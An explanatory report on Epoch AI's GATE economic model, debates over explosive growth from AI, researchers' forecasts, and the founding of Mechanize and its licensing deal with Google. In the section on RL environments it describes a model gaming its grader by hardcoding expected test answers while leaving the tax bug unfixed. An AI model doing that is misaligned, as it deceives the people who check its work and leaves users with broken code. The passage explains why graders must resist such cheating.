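This example holds other capital fixed and assumes that AI work was already plentiful in the first 10% of tasks. If displaced workers could not change jobs, output would rise by only 20%.

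### What GATE produces, and what economists object to

In GATE's simulations, over a fifth of the world's yearly output goes into AI, Epoch AI reported in its review of 2025. In the default version, the planner starts investing at this rate immediately, long before AI earns much. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the best level of investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. They explained that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating their work sooner is worth a great deal.

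In GATE, world output grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely. Growth can pass 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, but AI must automate 50–70% of tasks for growth to pass 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth. Epoch AI says in GATE's documentation that these figures are not its forecasts, but what would follow if the model's assumptions were true.

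Economists have questioned many of those assumptions. In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell and Fradkin (2025) put the odds of 23% growth in 2027 at roughly one in a thousand. They pointed out that the model assumes every pair of tasks is equally substitutable, even trimming a hedge and driving a bus. They also found no justification for the shape of the automation curve. When Benzell entered the most pessimistic settings the online version allowed, the model still projected world growth of 10% in 2030.

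That last result follows from Epoch's assumption that AI can eventually do every task, given enough compute and better algorithms. GATE can therefore show how an economy might behave on the way to full automation, but it gives no evidence that full automation is possible. In its announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI accepts the related criticism that the model treats software as a perfect substitute for people in all work, although physical jobs would probably need robots as well.

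Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch and recommended publishing it, thought it treated the relationship between people and AI as too static. AI that begins by helping experienced staff might later supervise or replace them, so a fixed ρ could give the wrong path. He also wanted more attention to new kinds of work and to the harms of AI development, such as loss of control over weapons. Because companies do not bear all of those harms themselves, they may invest too much in AI rather than too little. The paper describes new tasks and changing relations between people and AI as omissions, some of which may be addressed in future versions.

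Potlogea and Ho answered other objections by adding three obstacles to the model: developers captured less of the value of their research, investors were unsure how much work AI could automate, and workers could not change jobs. With all three, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and explosive growth arrived around full automation. The first two obstacles together cut initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.

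Even 15% is far more than anyone was investing. Potlogea and Ho took the difference as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accepted that GATE might be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second explanation is at least as likely, because the model leaves out robots, competition between companies and legal limits on which jobs AI may do. They also concluded that Baumol effects are weaker than sceptics think, but they tested only one kind. GATE has many tasks but only one consumer product, so it cannot show what happens if people spend their new wealth on things that AI does not make cheaper.

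Other critics find GATE too cautious. It leaves out AI's effect on general scientific progress, which could raise growth further. It also doesn't allow for a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing many more chips or a much larger economy.

### The case for and against explosive growth

Before GATE, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviewed the arguments about whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, as the industrial revolution did. That would raise growth from its recent rate of about 3% a year to around 30%.

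They gave three reasons to expect it. First, doubling both workers and equipment can double output, and the extra workers also come up with more ideas, which raises output further. Human populations do not grow just because the economy does, but people could use extra output to build more AI workers. Second, the AI workforce could expand very fast. Third, if AI took over most tasks within a short period, gains that might have taken a century would arrive within that period.

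Erdil and Besiroglu weighed nine objections to this, including that governments might restrict AI, that developers might fail to make it do what people want, that land, energy and equipment might run short, and that automation might take a long time. They thought that none of these ruled out explosive growth, but that together they made high confidence in it unreasonable. GATE later addressed some of the objections about production. Its users can also test some kinds of regulation, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a tax on hardware, but not rules that would keep AI out of particular occupations.

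Many economists expect far less. Potlogea and Ho cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years. In the first episode of Epoch AI's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*, Besiroglu recalled that when he told a development economist that growth of 30% a year was plausible, the economist asked whether he meant 30% per decade.

In 2025 Erdil and Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy, rather than from scientific discovery, which the heads of the leading AI companies often stress. They said research accounts for only a modest part of economic growth. They added that researchers also run experiments, handle equipment and coordinate with other people, so an AI able to replace them could do most other jobs too.

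Their argument is stronger for medicine or chemistry than for AI research, much of which happens on computers. If AI can automate that research first, progress could speed up before the rest of the economy changes much. Economic output is also an incomplete measure of value, since a cure for cancer could be worth much more to people than it adds to national income.

### What the researchers themselves expect

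Henshall reported in 2024 that the staff's personal predictions for transformative AI ranged from a decade to a century away. Barnett gave a probability of his own in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, and Sevilla discussed training compute on *Epoch After Hours*. These and later forecasts concern different events:

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
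|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | 2023 | Transformative AI | 47% chance before 2043 |
| Epoch staff | June 2024 | Transformative AI | 10 to 100 years away |
| Sevilla | Late 2024 or early 2025 | Training runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030 | "Pretty confident" it can be done, if companies want to |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities | 2045 or later |
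| Founders of Mechanize | 2025 | Full automation of work | 10 to 30 years away |

Erdil and Besiroglu gave their forecast on the Dwarkesh podcast as they were leaving Epoch for Mechanize. They doubted that AI would suddenly improve itself to superhuman levels, but they did expect explosive economic growth eventually. Besiroglu's date is at least 16 years later than the median of the Direct Approach, which he helped create. Erdil's is hard to reconcile with GATE's default run, in which growth takes off in 2027. Neither man was necessarily inconsistent, since a model's results follow from its inputs, which its builder may doubt. Anyone who quotes "Epoch's forecast" should say whether it came from a model or a person, and what event it was about.

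Ten to 30 years means 2035 to 2055, which fits both Barnett's earlier estimate and the 2045 date. The range is too wide for events up to December 2026 to have confirmed or refuted it.

### "AI in 2030" against events

In September 2025 Epoch published *AI in 2030*, the report that Google DeepMind had commissioned. It extended current trends in compute, investment and benchmark scores to 2030, and predicted that by then AI would write complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language, help mathematicians turn rough proofs into formal ones, and answer open-ended questions about biology lab procedures.

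This forecast was too cautious about mathematics. In 2026, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician solved nearly half of FrontierMath's hardest tier, which goes well beyond tidying up a mathematician's draft.

Software has also advanced quickly, though less evenly. The model that built the Firefox attacks in 2026 did demanding work, but a computer could check the result. That November, even the leading models still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees on its own office tasks. This gap fits Erdil and Besiroglu's longer timelines, because replacing a worker takes more than solving well-defined problems. It could still close long before 2045. Progress in mathematics overtook the forecast in *AI in 2030* within about a year of publication, and the same could happen with office work.

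## Why did three researchers leave to found Mechanize, and what became of it?

Training an AI model to do office work requires realistic practice tasks and a reliable way to mark its attempts. Three former Epoch researchers founded Mechanize in April 2025 to supply both. Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch to start the company, and Matthew Barnett had left earlier.

### The announcement

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize on 17 April. They planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data that would enable "the full automation of the economy". AI models of the time were unreliable, handled long tasks badly and could not follow a long-term plan "without going off the rails". The founders thought models could overcome these weaknesses by practising in simulations of real jobs, including interruptions, colleagues and unclear goals.

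They were betting that most of AI's value would come from ordinary work, as Erdil and Barnett had argued earlier that year. To show the size of the market, they pointed out that workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. But no company could expect to earn that much by replacing workers with AI. If several companies sold AI labour, competition would push its price down towards the cost of running it, and customers would keep most of the savings. Mechanize planned to supply the developers of such AI, so it would receive only part of what they earned.

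The first backers were Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; the investor Daniel Gross; Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; the AI researcher Sholto Douglas; Marcus Abramovitch; and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel was already an investor when he interviewed two of the founders, Besiroglu and Erdil, on his podcast for about three hours at the company's launch.

### How an RL environment works

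Mechanize sells reinforcement learning environments to leading AI companies and does not train models itself. Each environment is a simulated task with automatic grading. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

Suppose an online shop charges tax on the full price of an item even when the customer has a discount code. An environment built around this fault might work as follows:

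1. The model receives a copy of the shop's code on an isolated computer, with a prompt asking it to correct the tax.
2. It reads the files, edits the code and runs the program, as a human programmer would, until it submits its solution.
3. A grading program runs tests that the model has not seen. Some check the tax on discounted orders, and others check that the rest of the shop still works.
4. The grader turns the results into a reward, such as 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails.
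5. The training software adjusts the model's parameters, making the actions that led to success more likely next time.

In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and the software compares each reward with the average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need a steady supply of new tasks that their latest models can do only some of the time, which is one reason to buy them from a specialist.

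The grader is the hardest part to build. A model might pass the tests by writing the expected answers into the code and leaving the tax calculation broken. If the grader rewards this, training teaches the model to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026), one Mechanize engineer takes about a week to build a task and spends most of that time making the grader fair, consistent and hard to fool. At that rate, the company's 35 or so employees would finish fewer than 2,000 tasks a year, even if they all built tasks full-time. One of the company's essays, *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, is also its case for charging more than a supplier of quick, simple tasks.

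AI companies can use the same environments to test models without training them. In May 2026 Mechanize released GBA Eval, which gives an AI agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch. An emulator is a program that lets another computer run the handheld console's games. Mechanize argued that existing public tests sometimes overstate and sometimes understate how well models can program, according to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese news report.

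Mechanize started with software because a computer can check whether code works. This was a sensible place to start, but it postponed the harder part of the founders' plan, which was to automate work that a program cannot easily grade, such as handling a dispute between colleagues or writing a report whose readers disagree about what it should contain. Success in software would not show that the same method can automate the rest of the economy.

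### Abundance and inevitability

Barnett and colleagues argued that automating all labour would probably cause explosive economic growth and "vast abundance", with much higher living standards and goods that nobody can yet imagine. They wanted to bring this about as soon as possible. If they are right about the benefits, every year of delay does great harm, because people go without treatments and comforts they could have had.

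Critics reply that displaced workers may not share in the gains. While some tasks still need people, workers who lose one job can move to another, and their pay may even rise as the economy grows. Under full automation, there would be no other jobs to move to. Income would go mainly to the owners of chips, land, energy and AI companies, and people who own little would depend on government payments or on being given a share of the wealth. They might not get that support, even if the economy could easily provide for everyone. In their announcement, the founders used wages to measure their market but did not explain how people would live without them.

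The founders have also argued that full automation will come regardless of what any one company does. Automation is so valuable that many companies and governments are pursuing it, and if one stops, its rivals can carry on. This is a fairly strong reply to the claim that closing Mechanize would have saved human jobs.

The argument is weaker against critics who say that people can still change when automation comes and what form it takes. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but many countries have banned cloning human babies and nobody is known to have done it. Automation would be harder to restrain, since it promises far more money. But even a delay of a few years could give governments time to change taxes and welfare, and researchers time to make AI systems safer. Whether a delay is worth its drawbacks depends largely on how well people would use the time.

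The founders' aim of bringing about automation as soon as possible is also hard to reconcile with this argument, because they must think their company can affect the timing. If it can, the company bears some responsibility for the results of going faster.

### The complaint about Epoch

Some critics were more troubled by Epoch's role. They complained that donors worried about the dangers of AI had funded the founders' research and helped build their reputations, and that both now benefited a company trying to speed up AI. The complaint came three months after the FrontierMath dispute, in which Besiroglu defended Epoch's dealings with OpenAI.

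Coefficient Giving, Epoch's main donor, had given Epoch about $13 million before April 2025. There is no evidence that it also funded Mechanize, and the company has not named it as a backer. But Mechanize's founders did benefit from their time at Epoch. Press reports on the company routinely introduce Besiroglu as a co-founder of Epoch. Mechanize's central bet came from work that Erdil and Barnett did as researchers, and the GATE model, to which both contributed, implies that the world should invest far more in automation.

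However, Epoch publishes most of its research, so any AI company could have used the same ideas. Its former staff have also moved into different kinds of work, including AI safety and policy research, and a donor who funds expertise in AI cannot control how the experts later use it.

In June 2025 Sevilla published *What is Epoch?*, which set out Epoch's neutrality and its rule that work that might speed up AI must mainly serve public understanding. Mechanize's work did not meet this rule because its main purpose is to advance automation. The founders would have had to leave Epoch to do it, whatever their colleagues thought of the idea.

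The essay explained to future donors what they would be paying for. It could not satisfy people who had supported Epoch because they believed it existed to make AI safer, since they objected partly to its neutrality. Coefficient Giving continued to support Epoch, and in 2026 it made its largest grant to the organization so far.

### The deal with Google

In April 2026 Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. At that price, the new investors would own less than 2% of the company. Its backers by then included Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

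On 5 August Business Insider reported, citing four people familiar with the talks, that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. Both companies declined to comment. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) explains that Google wanted to catch up in programming, where its AI agents had a weaker reputation than Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

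Business Insider reported on 11 September that the two companies had completed a deal:

| | Talks reported in August | Deal reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Price | More than $1.5 billion | Undisclosed |
| Staff | Some of about 35 employees would join Google | Besiroglu and more than a dozen others joined Google DeepMind |
| Technology | Non-exclusive licence | Non-exclusive licence |
| Mechanize | Would remain a separate company | Remains independent, with Guive Assadi as chief executive |

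The $1.5 billion that many people have described as the price of Mechanize was the reported value of the whole proposed arrangement, which could have included licence fees, salaries and payments to founders and investors. The figure came from unfinished talks. 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese account of the September report, describes the financial terms as public but gives no other figure. Nobody outside the deal knows whether Google paid more or less.

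Google has used this kind of arrangement several times. It licensed technology from the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024. In a 2025 deal with Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, it paid $2.4 billion in licence fees and hired key staff. In May 2026 it paid $80–90 million in a similar deal with Contextual AI, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* (2026). Hiring people and licensing technology gives Google much of what it would gain from buying a company, without the competition reviews that a takeover can bring.

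Besiroglu moved in August, according to his LinkedIn profile. Sina (新浪网) reported that the Mechanize staff who joined Google work mainly on mid-training. In this stage, which follows pre-training, developers train a model further on selected material, such as good code. The licence is non-exclusive, so Mechanize can still sell its technology to Google's rivals, though it has lost Besiroglu and many of its engineers.

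The deal strengthens the critics' complaint about Epoch in one respect, because one of Epoch's founders now works at a leading AI developer, in a group hired to improve its models. The deal also weakens the claim that Mechanize made no difference to the pace of AI, since Google evidently expected the company's people and technology to help it. But if they only help Google catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, the most advanced models may not arrive much sooner.

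Sina (新浪网) also says Mechanize has lost its founding team, which suggests that Erdil and Barnett no longer run it either. Where they now work is not public.

In November 2026, Erdil discussed the future of AI with Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI 2027 co-author who has advised Epoch, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that society needs a serious plan even if the lower figure is right. Erdil can hold this view and still think automation is inevitable, but only if people's choices can affect how it turns out.

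His median date for full automation is now 2040. When he left Epoch, he and Besiroglu expected artificial general intelligence in 2045 or later, so his forecast appears to have moved at least five years earlier. He also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.
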